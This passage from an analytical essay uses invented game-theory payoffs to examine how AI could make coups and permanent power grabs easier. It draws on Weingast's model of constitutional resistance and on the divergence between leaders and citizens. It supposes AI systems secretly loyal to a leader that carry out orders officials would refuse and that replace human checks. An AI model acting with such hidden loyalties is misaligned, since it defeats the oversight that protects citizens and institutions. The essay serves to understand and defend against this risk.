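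An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the game between two factions, such as a president's inner circle and a security service. Mutual restraint is again worth 0 to each faction, taking control is worth 1, living under the other is worth −3, and a failed coup is worth −2 to the plotters. Let f be the chance that soldiers and officials defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate. If both factions attempt one, refusals defeat both with probability f, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

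| Chance that refusals defeat a coup (f) | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 | Harmony |
| 40% | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 0.7 | −1.1 | −2.7 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When people are less likely to refuse, either faction's coup is more likely to succeed. T rises because a faction's own coup is more likely to work, and S falls because the other faction's is too. Fear appears once f is below 50%, and greed only once f is below about 33%. Fear appears first because each faction would lose more from the other's rule than it would gain from its own.

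At 40%, neither faction wants to seize power from a rival that is holding back, but each will attempt a coup unless it is more than 67% sure that the other won't. Secret loyalties would make that confidence hard to reach, because neither side could tell whether the other had already begun. A security service might then move first to survive. The Soviet plotters may have acted partly for this reason, since they expected to lose their posts.

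Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems not to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. In the example, measures that raised f from 10% back to 60% would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game. A government could impose these measures on AI companies. But a president planning a coup would be very unlikely to impose them on himself, so courts and legislatures would need their own ways to inspect the systems the executive uses.

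### Constitutions and the power to resist

A constitution restrains a ruler only if somebody will defend it. Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, models this with a ruler and two groups of citizens. If both groups resist when the ruler breaks the rules, the ruler loses power. If only one resists, the ruler wins and that group is worse off than if it had done nothing. A ruler who expects both to resist respects the limits. This restraint is an equilibrium, but it lasts only while each group expects the other to resist.

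Suppose the ruler threatens the rights of both groups. Losing its rights would cost a group 3, and resisting costs 1. These numbers are also invented. One group's payoffs are:

| | Other group resists | Other group submits |
|---|---|---|
| Resists | −1 | −4 |
| Submits | −3 | −3 |

This is a stag hunt in which resisting is the cooperative choice. A group should resist if it is more than one-third sure that the other will. Written limits raise that confidence, because everyone can see from them which acts call for resistance. Weingast's main example is England in the 1680s. The Tories had tolerated the Crown's attacks on their opponents, the Whigs, until James II threatened Tory interests too. The two parties combined against him in 1688, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things that no monarch could lawfully do.

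Automated police and soldiers would make resistance less effective. If joint resistance succeeds only half the time, each group needs to be 67% sure that the other will resist. If it succeeds less than a third of the time, a group should submit even if it is certain that the other will resist. AI surveillance could also make resistance more costly by identifying the first protesters. If the cost rose from 1 to 2, submission would be the better choice whenever the chance of success was below two-thirds. James II fell partly because some of his officers joined William of Orange's invading army, which soldiers designed to be loyal would not have done.

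People might not notice that resistance could no longer protect their constitution. While a ruler obeys the rules, nobody has to resist, so nobody learns whether resistance would still work. A ruler with better information about the police and army could discover the change first. Ambitious factions could discover it too, which would give them more reason to fear each other.

### Leaders and citizens

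Citizens and their leader can be in different games, because the leader may gain from a lock-in that harms almost everyone else. The table shows this for the stag hunt with catastrophe risks of 20% and 25%, L = 1 and D = 9. Only W, the value each person puts on their own country's victory, varies.

| | W | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens who would share in the victory | 1 | −1 | −2.25 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
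| Leader who would rule permanently | 3 | 0.6 | −1.5 | −2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Citizens who would lose their freedom to the leader | −1 | −2.6 | −3 | −2.6 | Harmony |

The citizens in the first row would be happy with a treaty if they trusted the other country to keep it, but their leader would break it. The citizens in the last row would want their country to hold back even if its rival were making a bid, since they would lose their freedom whichever side won. Public support for restraint therefore does little to reassure a foreign rival if the leader can act without the public.

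Leaders have gambled with their countries for personal reasons before. Hein Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that Germany's rulers raised their aims during the First World War even as their prospects worsened, because they expected even a moderate defeat to bring revolution and thought only a large victory would keep them in power.

But a leader can't yet make such a bid alone, and many of the people whose help he needs would lose by it. Katzke and Futerman include the concentration of power at home among the harms of racing. Much of that harm would fall on ministers, generals and judges. A ruler who could replace them with AI would have no need to reward them, so his promises to do so would have little credibility. If they understood this, their payoffs would be closer to those in the table's last row than to the leader's, and they would have reason to refuse while he still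 depended on them.

Staff at AI companies have similar power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. They could have used the same threat to restrain a leader. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

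Whether officials would refuse is less certain. They face the same problem as Weingast's citizens, since an official who refuses alone loses their job and changes nothing. A leader can appoint loyal people and present a bid for control as defence against a foreign rival. An AI system secretly loyal to the leader might also carry out orders that officials would otherwise have had the chance to refuse. Officials also lose power as AI takes over their work, so they would have to act early, when the danger was still easy to dismiss.

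While that power lasts, it reassures foreign rivals too. If a government needs thousands of people to prepare a bid for permanent control, any one of them might expose the bid. A small secret project that used AI for most of its research would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.
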